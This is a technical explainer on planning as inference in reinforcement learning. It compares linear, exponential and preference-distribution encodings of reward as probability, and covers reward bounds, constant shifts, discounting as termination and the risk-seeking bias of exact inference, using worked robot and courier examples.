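# Encoding goals as probabilities: reward bounds, constant shifts, and discounting as termination

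## Rewards, utilities and the idea of conditioning on success

Planning as inference is an approach to decision-making, with branches in reinforcement learning, control theory and theoretical neuroscience, that treats the choice of actions as a question about probabilities. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, ordinarily expresses a goal as a number, the total reward, which is high for a good plan. Planning as inference expresses the goal as an event. The planner supposes that things went well and asks which actions would most probably have led to that. This requires a probability of things going well, which must be derived from the reward. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because rewards can be any number, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

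### The decision problem

The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, which are the situations an agent can be in; actions, which are what it can do in them; and the dynamics of the environment, which give a probability distribution over the next state for every pair of state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number, r(s, a), to taking action a in state s.

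A warehouse robot in a hall has two steps left in its shift, and its goal is to reach its charging dock. It can take the corridor or the ramp. The corridor is long but reliable, and gives a reward of −1 on each step. The ramp gives a reward of −1 on the first step. With probability 0.9, that step brings the robot to the dock, where it waits with reward 0 on the second step. With probability 0.1, the robot topples, and getting it upright on the second step gives a reward of −4.

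A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the ramp" and "toss a coin between ramp and corridor" are both policies. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The robot's three possible trajectories have returns of −2 (corridor), −1 (ramp, clean) and −5 (ramp, topple). Always taking the ramp therefore has an expected return of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4, which is higher than the corridor's −2.

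Many problems also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth −1.9 and the ramp −1.36 on average, so the ranking here does not change. In problems without a fixed end, a γ below 1 also keeps the return finite.

The classical way to find the best policy uses Bellman's equation: the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Working backwards from the toppled state, worth −4, and the dock, worth 0, we find that the ramp is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4), which is −1.4 again. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes this as a "control culture", in which researchers take the dynamics and the reward as given and look for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. An older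 theory deals with the separate question of whether the reward expresses what anybody wanted.

### What it means to keep a preference

That theory is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as the orthodox normative theory of choice. It deals with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If an outcome is a whole trajectory, then every policy is a lottery over trajectories. Taking the ramp is a lottery with a 90% chance of a clean run and a 10% chance of a fall, and taking the corridor is a lottery with a single certain outcome. A person's preferences are a ranking of all possible lotteries, including those that no policy offers.

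In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which rankings a single number per outcome can represent. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state the four axioms in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* as follows.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries p and q, either p is at least as good as q or q is at least as good as p. If both hold, the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
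- Independence: for any weight α from 0 up to but not including 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)q is at least as good as αp + (1−α)r exactly when q is at least as good as r. Mixing the same thing into both sides, in the same proportion, does not alter their order.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high. Without the continuity axiom, utilities become lists of numbers compared in order of priority instead of single numbers, as Melvin Hausner showed in 1954.

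In the robot example, we can set the utility of the best outcome (a clean ramp run) to 1 and that of the worst (toppling) to 0. By continuity, there is some probability p for which a gamble with probability p of a clean run and 1 − p of toppling is exactly as good as taking the corridor for certain. That p is the corridor's utility. If the returns above reflect the true preferences, p is 0.75, since 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−5) = −2. The real ramp works with probability 0.9, which is more than 0.75, so the robot should take it.

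The theorem determines u only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The utilities −1, −2 and −5 describe the same preferences as 1, 0.75 and 0, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The ratios between gaps are the same on every such scale, so the corridor is always three quarters of the way up from the worst outcome to the best.

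This gives a strict standard for any encoding of rewards as probabilities. To preserve a preference, an encoding must rank all lotteries as before, not just the certain outcomes. Suppose a conversion left the clean ramp at 1 and the topple at 0 but moved the corridor from 0.75 to 0.5. The three outcomes would stay in the same order. But with an older ramp that works only 60% of the time, the corridor is better under the original values (0.75 against 0.6), while the ramp is better under the converted ones (0.6 against 0.5). Getting the best policy right is not enough either, because people often have to choose between policies that all fall short of the best. Shakerinava and colleagues count the reliable comparison of such policies among the main advantages of expected utility.

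The freedom to add a constant applies to the utility of a whole trajectory. But adding the same constant to the reward of every step is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length.

### Supposing success and inferring the actions

Probabilistic inference usually runs from evidence to hidden causes, as when a speech recogniser infers words from sounds. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* explains how to apply it to planning with three linked variables, X, Y and Z. If X is where we are and Z is where we want to be, treating both as known lets us infer Y, the step between them. Toussaint gives the example of a person who walks past an advertisement for ice cream and forms a "mental observation" of eating one later. Once that future event is treated as observed, ordinary inference can work out what happens between now and then, including the person's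 actions.

A reward function is more graded than a single desired end point, so the method needs one more ingredient. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a binary variable to each time step, equal to 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 otherwise. Success event is a better name, since nothing about a single step need be optimal in the everyday sense. Its probability depends on the reward:

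p(success at step t | state s, action a) = exp(r(s, a))

A step with reward 0 is certain to succeed, a step with reward −1 succeeds with probability 0.37, and one with reward −4 succeeds with probability 0.018. Other formulas are possible, and the next section compares them. This one is convenient because the exponential function turns the return, which is a sum over steps, into the probability that every step succeeds, which is a product over steps.

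Now suppose that every step was a success. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given that supposition is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability that all its steps succeed:

p(trajectory | success at every step) ∝ p(s₁) × [product over t of p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] × exp(total reward)

The first two factors together give the trajectory's probability under the dynamics, and the last is the exponential of its return. The formula leaves out the policy because Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, which contributes the same factor to every trajectory. He points out that this loses no generality, because a non-uniform prior can always be moved into the reward.

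For the robot the calculation fits in a small table.

| Trajectory | Dynamics probability | Return | exp(return) | Product | Share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, clean | 0.9 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.3311 | 70.9% |
| Corridor | 1 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.1353 | 29.0% |
| Ramp, topple | 0.1 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.1% |

Adding up the shares by first action gives a policy in which the robot takes the ramp with probability 0.71 and the corridor with probability 0.29.

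Longer problems have too many trajectories to list, so the computation runs backwards, much as Bellman's does. For each state and action, Levine defines a message β(s, a), the probability that every step from now to the end succeeds if the agent takes action a in state s. At the last step this is exp(r). At earlier steps it is exp(r) times the average of the next state's message over the dynamics. For the ramp this gives exp(−1) × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.018), or 0.332, and for the corridor exp(−2), or 0.135. The probability of each action is then proportional to its message, which gives the same 71 to 29 split. The logarithms of the messages behave like the values in Bellman's equation, with a softened maximum in place of a hard one, and Levine calls them soft value functions.

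Bellman's classical method takes the ramp every time, for an average return of −1.4. The inferred policy sometimes takes the corridor, and its average return is about −1.57. When every action has a deterministic result, this randomness is the only difference between the two policies. The trajectory with the highest return is then the most probable, and the probability of other trajectories falls exponentially as their return decreases.

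The other difference, in the table's last row, is that conditioning on success changes the probability that the robot topples on the ramp, which it can't control. A robot that takes the ramp topples 10% of the time, but this falls to about 0.2% when we also condition on everything having gone well. Levine calls such value estimates optimistic and warns that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour, since one excellent but unlikely result can make an action look good.

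### Where the idea came from

Toussaint traces the idea back to influence diagrams, a graphical notation for decision problems. Researchers using these diagrams replaced the utility function with a random "success event" whose probability was proportional to the total utility, so that they could use standard inference algorithms. Hagai Attias applied a version of the idea to sequential planning in 2003. He fixed the number of steps in advance, conditioned on a start state and a goal state, and computed the most probable sequence of actions between them. His method was influential, but the sequence it finds does not always maximise the expected return.

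Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, closed that gap. Their model has a single reward event at the end of a run of random length, rather than a success event at every step. They choose the distribution of lengths so that the probability of the reward event is proportional to the expected discounted return. Maximising this probability is therefore equivalent to maximising the return. They treat the policy as a parameter and improve it through repeated rounds of inference. On a 100 by 100 maze with noisy movement, their planner found the same policies as two classical algorithms in all the states it was at all likely to visit.

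In a longer report of the same year, *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006) mention exponentiated rewards as a possible way to turn the sum into a product. They explain that they prefer the random-length model, partly because of how it handles discounting and problems with no fixed end. Toussaint later stated that conditioning on reward at every step is not equivalent to maximising expected return, and the robot's 71 to 29 result supports this. He also acknowledged that in the plain, fully observed case the new method ends up very close to policy iteration, a textbook algorithm. He expected the gains to come in problems with hidden or richly structured states.

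The exponential approach has several origins. Emanuel Todorov worked out a duality between optimal control and the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a moving system's state from noisy measurements. Brian Ziebart developed maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for its randomness as well as its return. Bert Kappen's KL control penalizes the controller for pushing a system away from what it would do if left alone. It measures the push with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Levine's tutorial presents all three as the same basic framework under different names. It also corrects the robot's overconfidence about the ramp. When chance plays a part, Levine replaces exact conditioning with variational inference, which searches for the best approximation within a restricted family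 of distributions. He restricts the family so that only the policy can change, with the dynamics held fixed.

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others proposed that organisms perceive, learn and act by minimising a single quantity, the variational free energy. It encodes preferences in the agent's own model of the world, as a prior distribution tilted towards the observations the agent would like to have, rather than in a separate success variable. The agent then expects the observations it prefers and acts to bring them about. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares this with the approach of Levine's tutorial and identifies the main difference as how value enters the model. A separate success variable keeps the agent's goals out of its model of the world, which stays accurate. A tilted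 prior mixes the goals into that model, but it also adds a term to the agent's objective that favours informative observations.

All of these methods need a goal expressed as a probability, which an ordinary reward function is not. If docking earned the robot +3, Levine's formula would give a success probability of about 20, but a probability cannot exceed 1. This raises the questions of what conditions a reward must meet before it can be treated as a probability, and whether stretching, shifting or capping it to meet them changes the agent's goal.

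## Three ways to write a reward as a probability

Levine's formula gives the +3 docking reward a probability greater than 1 because it exponentiates the reward directly. The three main ways to avoid this differ in what the designer must know about the reward beforehand, and in whether the zero point and unit of the reward scale affect the result. The example for all three is a courier robot that sets out with a parcel and may deliver it (reward 2), bring it back (reward 0) or lose it (reward −1).

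### The linear encoding

The linear encoding makes the probability of success equal to the reward's position between the worst and the best possible reward:

p(success | s, a) = (r(s, a) − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Delivery gets probability 1, loss gets 0, and the returned parcel gets (0 + 1)/(2 + 1), or one third. Toussaint and Storkey use this idea when they assume that every reward is either 0 or 1. They justify the assumption in a footnote by noting that binary rewards can produce any expected reward between 0 and 1, which is the general case "modulo rescaling". The longer report by Toussaint and colleagues rescales rewards with the formula above and adds that rewards already between 0 and 1 can be used directly as probabilities.

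Rescaling works only if the reward is bounded both below and above, a condition that the phrase "modulo rescaling" leaves unstated. If a courier loses one point for every hour of delay, and delays can last indefinitely, there is no r_min to subtract.

When both bounds exist, neither the zero point nor the unit of the reward matters. If we double every reward and add 7, the rewards become 11, 7 and 5, and the returned parcel still has a probability of (7 − 5)/(11 − 5), or one third. The bounds do not have to be tight. With −4 and 6 in place of −1 and 2, the three probabilities become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. They are closer together, but the returned parcel's probability is still a third of the way from the lost parcel's to the delivered parcel's.

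In *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, Wu and Khardon (2022) use a shorter formula, the reward divided by its maximum. This works only if no reward is negative, and it would give the lost parcel a probability of −0.5.

### The exponential encoding

The exponential encoding subtracts the maximum reward before exponentiating:

p(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a) − r_max)

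Without the subtraction, delivery would succeed with "probability" exp(2), or 7.39. Success and failure must add up to 1, so failure would have a probability of −6.39. After the subtraction, the three success probabilities are 1, 0.135 and 0.050.

Levine requires rewards to be negative, though a reward of exactly 0 also works and makes success certain. He considers this requirement mild because subtracting the maximum from any reward that is bounded above gives an equivalent reward. His derivation uses a fixed number of steps, so the subtraction lowers every return by the same amount. This no longer holds if some episodes end early.

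The encoding does not require a lower bound on the reward. A reward of −1000 gives an extremely small but positive success probability, so the courier's unlimited delays cause no difficulty.

On the other hand, the unit of reward now matters. Doubling all three rewards leaves delivery at 1 but moves the other two outcomes to 0.018 and 0.002. Many versions make the unit explicit by dividing the reward by a number called the temperature. Levine points out that a temperature adds no generality, since we could rescale the reward instead, but it shows how the unit affects the inferred policy. As the temperature falls towards zero, the policy approaches the one that classical control would choose, and as it rises, the policy's randomness counts for more relative to the reward. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (Kobayashi and Yoshizawa, 2021) subtracts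 the maximum reward c and divides by the temperature τ, which gives exp((r − c)/τ).

We can avoid reward bounds by using a function whose output always stays between 0 and 1. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) applies the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), to the discounted reward, which gives our three outcomes 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. However, the zero point of the reward scale now matters. The returned parcel is 38% of the way up from loss to delivery, but 51% if we first add 1 to every reward. The sigmoid also makes the algebra harder. For comparison, the paper derives an exponential version whose formulas stay exact when the state changes with Gaussian noise, whereas the sigmoid version needs an approximation.

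### The preference distribution

The linear and exponential encodings answer the question "given this outcome, how probable is success?" A preference distribution has no success event. It assigns a probability to each outcome itself:

p(o) = exp(R(o)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R(o′)) over all outcomes o′

For the courier, Z = 7.39 + 1 + 0.37 = 8.76, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The table compares the three encodings.

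| Outcome | Reward | Linear: p(success) | Exponential: p(success) | Preference: p(outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.844 |
| Brought back | 0 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| Lost | −1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.042 |

Only the last column has to add up to 1. It equals the exponential column divided by that column's total, 1.185, so the ratio between any two outcomes is the same in both columns.

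Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a designer using a preference distribution doesn't need to know the maximum reward. The designer can also start from the probabilities. Assigning 70%, 20% and 10% to the three outcomes sets the gap between the first two rewards at ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25 nats, and the gap between the last two at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms. As in the exponential encoding, the unit of reward matters, so doubling the courier's rewards changes the courier's distribution to 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%.

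The new condition is that Z must be finite. This always holds for a finite list of outcomes, but for an infinite list, an upper bound on the reward does not guarantee it. Suppose the courier may return on any of days 1, 2, 3, …, and every return has reward 0. The reward is bounded above by 0, and the exponential encoding gives every outcome a success probability of 1. But Z is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so the preference distribution does not exist.

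The rewards have to fall fast enough for Z to be finite. If returning on day n has reward −ln n, then Z is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If we double those rewards, Z becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether the distribution exists. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) uses only finite sums, so this problem does not arise there.

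### Reward as cross-entropy

Nuijten and colleagues also prove an identity that connects the preference distribution p to ordinary reward maximisation. Let q be the distribution over outcomes that a policy produces. The cross-entropy from q to p is the average of −ln p(o) over outcomes o drawn from q. It is low when the policy mostly produces outcomes that have a high probability under p.

The proof takes two steps. They scale the reward by a positive number λ, so that p(o) is proportional to exp(λR(o)) and ln p(o) equals λR(o) − ln Z. Averaging over q and rearranging then gives

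expected reward = −(1/λ) × cross-entropy + (1/λ) × ln Z

Since Z does not depend on the policy, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy also has the highest expected reward. The same identity holds at each time step, and the terms add up across steps.

We can check this with a courier who delivers the parcel half the time, brings it back a quarter of the time and loses it a quarter of the time. The expected reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With λ = 1, ln Z is 2.17 and the cross-entropy is 1.42 nats, and their difference is also 0.75. A courier who always brings the parcel back has an expected reward of 0 and a cross-entropy of 2.17 nats, so the two policies differ by 0.75 on both measures.

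The identity holds for cross-entropy but not for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which inference methods more often minimise. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q, so minimising it favours policies that spread their outcomes. If the courier could choose its outcome freely, minimising cross-entropy would make it deliver every time, for a reward of 2. It would instead copy the preference distribution if it minimised the divergence, deliberately losing 4.2% of its parcels and earning an average reward of about 1.65.

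Standard variational inference minimises the divergence, so a planner meant to maximise expected reward needs a modified objective. Nuijten and colleagues add a correction, taken from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and others, that penalises randomness in the choice of actions.

### From one step to many

Suppose the robot now carries two parcels, one after the other, instead of one. In plan A it delivers the first and loses the second, for a return of 2 − 1 = 1. In plan B it brings both back, for a return of 0.

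Under the exponential encoding, the probability that both steps succeed is 1 × 0.050 = 0.050 for plan A and 0.135 × 0.135 = 0.018 for plan B. The plan with the higher return has the higher probability. Because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, the product for a run of T steps is exp(return − T × r_max), and T × r_max is the same for all runs of the same length.

The linear encoding fails this test. Its probabilities for two successes are 1 × 0 = 0 for plan A and 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.11 for plan B, so the worse plan gets the higher probability. A single step with probability 0 makes the product 0, however good the other steps are.

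The solution is to count only one step, chosen at random. If we toss a coin to decide which parcel to look at, plan A succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 0.5, and plan B with probability one third. Both probabilities equal (return + 2)/6, so the success probability is again the return on a different scale.

Toussaint and Storkey use runs of random length for the same purpose. They set the probability of stopping at step t, counting from 0, to (1 − γ)γᵗ, which makes the probability of the reward event exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return.

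Toussaint and colleagues acknowledge that rewards at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated in the original problem. This construction has only one reward per run, so it cannot represent that correlation. They point out that this does not change the expected return, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not its terms are correlated. The missing correlation would matter, though, to someone who also cared about how widely returns vary.

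Wu and Khardon build a version for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. A single success variable that depended on every step's reward would have as many inputs as there are steps, so inference would take a lot of computation. They instead use a chain of binary variables with two inputs each. At step t, the chain takes the current step's reward event with probability 1/t and otherwise keeps its previous value. After three steps, the last variable holds the first step's event with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or one third, and is equally likely to hold either of the other two. Wu and Khardon prove that the expected value of the last variable is proportional to the expected total reward.

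They also tested how much the choice of encoding matters in practice, on six problem domains from a 2011 planning competition with ten instances each. They used mean-field inference, an approximation that treats the variables as independent. Conditioning on success at every step, which corresponds to exponentiated rewards, gave better plans than conditioning on the final variable of the chain in two of the six domains. Both did worse than belief propagation, another approximation, applied directly to the probability of final success. In these experiments, the quality of the approximation mattered more than the encoding.

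### Giving up the reading as a probability

Levine also describes a way to use exponentiated rewards without an upper bound on the reward. He replaces the conditional probability with a factor, which is a non-negative weight on each combination of state, action and success variable. Factors can exceed 1 because the model converts them to probabilities only at the end, by dividing by their total. Levine sets the factor to exp(r) when the step succeeds. The factor for failure does not matter, because the inference always conditions on success.

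One can then delete the success variables and attach exp(r) directly to each state and action. This gives the formulation that Ziebart used, a conditional random field. Levine stresses that the inference procedure is the same in all these versions. *Not all uncertainty is alike* similarly concludes that the "probabilities" above 1 produced by positive rewards are harmless for the inference itself.

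In the courier example, the weights are 7.39, 1 and 0.37. If the three outcomes were equally likely beforehand, dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The exponential encoding with r_max subtracted gives the same probabilities after conditioning on success, because subtracting r_max multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

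In the factor version, intermediate quantities are no longer probabilities. For example, Levine's backward message β can be 7.39 or 7,000, so it is only a relative score and not a probability of success. There is also no failure event with its own probability, so methods that learn from failure can't use this version. The total must still be finite, so an infinite set of outcomes can cause the same trouble as it does for a preference distribution.

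Kobayashi and Yoshizawa use a method of this kind to train a robot's policy to move towards the behaviour inferred from success and away from the behaviour inferred from failure. The method uses the value V of a state, the value Q of an action in that state, and the largest possible value C. In the success branch, the weight on an action is exp((Q − C)/τ) divided by exp((V − C)/τ), so C cancels. In the failure branch, the weight is 1 − exp((Q − C)/τ) divided by 1 − exp((V − C)/τ), so C does not cancel, and they note that C is generally unknown.

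They deal with this by subtracting the second weight from the first. The result simplifies to

(exp((Q − V)/τ) − 1) / (1 − exp((V − C)/τ))

They then multiply by the denominator, which removes C. This preserves the sign of every update, so good actions still become more likely and bad ones less likely. But the denominator varies by state, so removing it changes how much each state counts. For example, suppose τ = 1 and an action is 0.1 better than its state's value. Before the multiplication, its weight is 0.58 if the state's value is 0.2 below the maximum and 0.11 if it is 3 below. Afterwards, the weight is 0.105 in both cases. The practical formula therefore loses the original's extra emphasis on states whose values are already close to the maximum.

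### When nobody knows the maximum

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out what rewards exist as it goes along. Suppose that the courier discovers express delivery, with a reward of 4. With the old maximum of 2 still in place, the exponential encoding gives express delivery a probability of 7.39, and the linear encoding gives it 1.67. Capping both at 1 would produce valid probabilities, but it would also make express delivery exactly as good as ordinary delivery, so the agent would have no reason to prefer it. The encodings have to be recalculated:

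| Outcome | Reward | Linear | Exponential | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express delivery | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.862 |
| Delivered | 2 | 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| Brought back | 0 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Lost | −1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Within each column, the probabilities of the three old outcomes have shrunk by the same factor, which is 0.6 in the first column, 0.135 in the second and 0.138 in the third. The ratios between them have not changed, so an agent choosing only among the old outcomes would infer the same policy as before. Any stored quantities need updating, though. In the exponential encoding, each backward message is multiplied by exp(−2) for every remaining step, so its logarithm, the soft value, falls by 2 per remaining step. An agent that mixed old and new soft values would be comparing numbers with different zero points.

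Suppose now that the original courier, with its three outcomes, discovers a new worst outcome: it can be wrecked, with a reward of −4. The exponential encoding gives this a success probability of exp(−6), or 0.002, and leaves the others alone. The preference distribution barely changes. But the linear encoding now gives 1, 0.67 and 0.5 to the three old outcomes. This raises the lost parcel's probability from 0 to 0.5 and changes the ratios between the old outcomes' probabilities. For the linear encoding, then, an unknown minimum is more disruptive than an unknown maximum.

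This matters in reward-weighted regression, a learning method that has no success event. The agent acts with its current policy, then fits a new policy to those actions, weighting each one by the return that followed. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the policy can take any form, the new probability of an action is its old probability times Q/V. The paper explains that rewards must be strictly positive for the method to treat them as an unnormalised probability distribution.

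Otherwise the update can fail, as it does with the courier's raw rewards. Suppose the courier has three actions, each certain to lead to a different one of the original outcomes, and starts by choosing each with probability one third. The value V of this policy is (2 + 0 − 1)/3, or one third. The update then assigns the actions 2, 0 and −1, which add up to 1 but are not all probabilities, because 2 and −1 lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

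Adding 2 to every reward gives weights of 4, 2 and 1, and a new policy of 57%, 29% and 14%. After four rounds the courier delivers more than 90% of the time. Adding 100 instead also gives positive weights, but 102, 100 and 99 are so nearly equal that the policy after the first round is 34%, 33% and 33%, and the courier needs 124 rounds to reach 90%. A designer who does not know the worst reward and adds a very large constant to be safe therefore makes learning slower.

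Štrupl and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the best possible policy if the policy is not restricted to a particular form, such as a neural network. They consider only linear transformations of the reward, so they need a known lower bound on it. Many reward-weighted methods instead use an exponential, because it makes any reward positive without such a bound. An earlier paper on the method claimed that positive, strictly increasing transformations of a certain class leave the optimal policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample in which such a transformation changes it.

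## Which rankings of risky options survive

The exponential encoding keeps the order of sure outcomes but can change the order of risky options, depending on whether the planner averages over chance before or after exponentiating.

Suppose a sure option gives a reward of −1, and a gamble gives 0 or −3 with equal probability. The sure option has the higher expected reward, −1 against −1.5. With bounds of −3 and 0, the linear encoding turns rewards of 0, −1 and −3 into success probabilities of 1, 0.67 and 0. The sure option therefore still ranks higher, with a success probability of 0.67 against 0.5 for the gamble. The ranking is preserved for any pair of options because the linear encoding only shifts rewards and scales them by a positive factor, which changes expected rewards in the same way.

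Under the exponential encoding, the sure option succeeds with probability exp(−1), or 0.368. The gamble succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.050, or 0.525, so it now looks better. Taking logarithms converts these probabilities back to the reward scale, giving −1 for the sure option and −0.645 for the gamble. These are the exact-inference scores, each the logarithm of the average of exp(return). If we take the logarithm before averaging, the gamble is worth −1.5 again.

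### Two backups

A backup is a rule for computing the value of an action from the values of the states that may follow it. Levine derives one backup for each order of averaging.

The exact-inference backup comes straight from the messages of the first section. The message β(s, a) is exp(r) times the average message of the next state. Writing Q(s, a) for the logarithm of β(s, a) and V(s) for the logarithm of the state's own message, and taking logarithms of both sides, we get

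Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp V(s′)]

where E is the average over next states s′ under the dynamics. The state's value is V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions, which is the softened maximum.

For the fixed-dynamics backup, Levine searches for a distribution over trajectories that is as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution given success. He allows only candidates that combine the true dynamics with some policy π. The divergence compares the logarithms of the two distributions. The same dynamics terms appear in both, so they cancel, and minimising the divergence amounts to maximising

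sum over steps of E[r(s, a) + H(π)]

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy in that state, the average of −ln π(a|s). We can maximise this from the last step backwards. At the last step, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r), and the maximum it achieves is ln Σ exp(r), which is V(s). One step earlier, an action brings its own reward plus the average of V over next states. The planner cannot change the weights in that average, so

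Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

with V defined as before. This is Bellman's equation with a softened maximum.

When an action has only one possible result, the two backups agree because the logarithm undoes the exponential. When it has several, ln E[exp V] is larger than E[V] if the possible next states differ in value, and equal to it otherwise. For the robot on the ramp, the fixed-dynamics backup gives −1.4, the true expected return, and the exact backup gives −1.10.

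### Where the optimism comes from

As with the robot on the ramp, conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes. The gamble pays 0 with probability 0.5, but given success, that probability rises to 0.5/0.525, or 95.3%.

An identity that Theodorou and Todorov, in *Information Theoretic views of Path Integral Control*, take from earlier work in control theory makes the cost of this luck explicit. Let p be the true distribution over outcomes and let q be any other. Then

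ln E_p[exp(R)] = the maximum over q of (E_q[R] − KL(q‖p))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The exact-inference score is therefore what an agent would get if it could replace the true odds with odds of its choosing, at a price of one unit of reward per nat of divergence. With the gamble's true odds there is nothing to pay, and the total is −1.5. With 95.3% on the good outcome, the average reward is −0.142 and the price is 0.502, for a total of −0.645. No other odds do better. Levine interprets the method in the same way, as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics and pays for using it. The agent has no such control over a coin toss, so an agent that takes the gamble will average −1.5.

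Theodorou and Todorov also treat the opposite sign and show that it corresponds to control against an opponent who disturbs the system and is penalised for doing so. The score is then −ln E[exp(−R)], which gives the gamble −2.36, well below its average. A success event whose probability rises exponentially with reward cannot produce this cautious score, but a failure event can. If each outcome fails with probability exp(R_min − R), the sure option fails with probability 0.135 and the gamble with probability 0.525, so a planner who minimises failure takes the sure option. This encoding needs a lower bound on the return instead of an upper one.

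In KL control, the controller acts by changing the transition probabilities and is penalized for the divergence. The agent can therefore make favorable outcomes more likely, and the exact score is the correct value. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, object that this assumes some policy can produce the required transitions, and in general none can. In their example, a one-step problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, the controller can shift the mean of the next state but not its variance.

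### The exact score is an exponential utility

The logarithm is increasing, so ranking options by ln E[exp(R)] gives the same order as ranking them by E[exp(R)], which is the expected utility when a return of R has utility exp(R). The resulting preferences are coherent, since they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But they are risk-seeking, so they differ from those of a designer who wants the highest average return.

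Economists and control theorists studied this utility long before anyone used it for planning as inference. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give the general form as

(1/λ) × ln E[exp(λ × return)]

A positive λ produces risk-seeking, a negative λ produces risk aversion, and as λ approaches 0 the score approaches the expected return. For a success event, we multiply the rewards by λ before exponentiating, where λ is one divided by the temperature.

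Adding a constant c to every total return multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so each option's score rises by c and the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying the returns by a positive number can reverse the ranking. If we multiply all the rewards in the example by 0.1, the sure option scores −0.100 and the gamble −0.139, so the sure option now ranks higher. The ranking switches at a factor of about 0.48, where both options succeed with probability 0.618. Recording the same rewards in different units can therefore change which option is chosen.

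Theodorou and Todorov's expansion shows that, for small λ, the score is approximately the average return plus λ/2 times the variance. The gamble's variance is 2.25, so at λ = 0.1 the approximation is −1.5 + 0.1125 = −1.3875, close to the exact value of −1.388. At λ = 1 the approximation is −0.375 but the exact value is −0.645, because the higher-order terms also matter at that size of λ.

Marthe and colleagues explain that, in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, only linear and exponential expected utilities have their own Bellman equations, so the exponential is also the only curved utility that a simple backup can handle. They credit the exponential equation to Howard and Matheson (1972). It works because exp(r + G) = exp(r) × exp(G), where r is the reward already collected and G is the return still to come. The factor exp(r) is the same for every remaining choice,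 so it doesn't affect which one is best. With a utility such as the square root of the return, the planner would have to remember how much reward it had collected.

Discounting disturbs this, because exp(λ(r + γG)) equals exp(λr) × exp(λγG), so λ shrinks by a factor of γ at every step. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) describes research on the discounted case as limited compared with work on average reward. The paper reports no earlier tabular algorithm (one that stores a separate value for every state and action) in its literature review that learns the best stationary policy for the discounted criterion.

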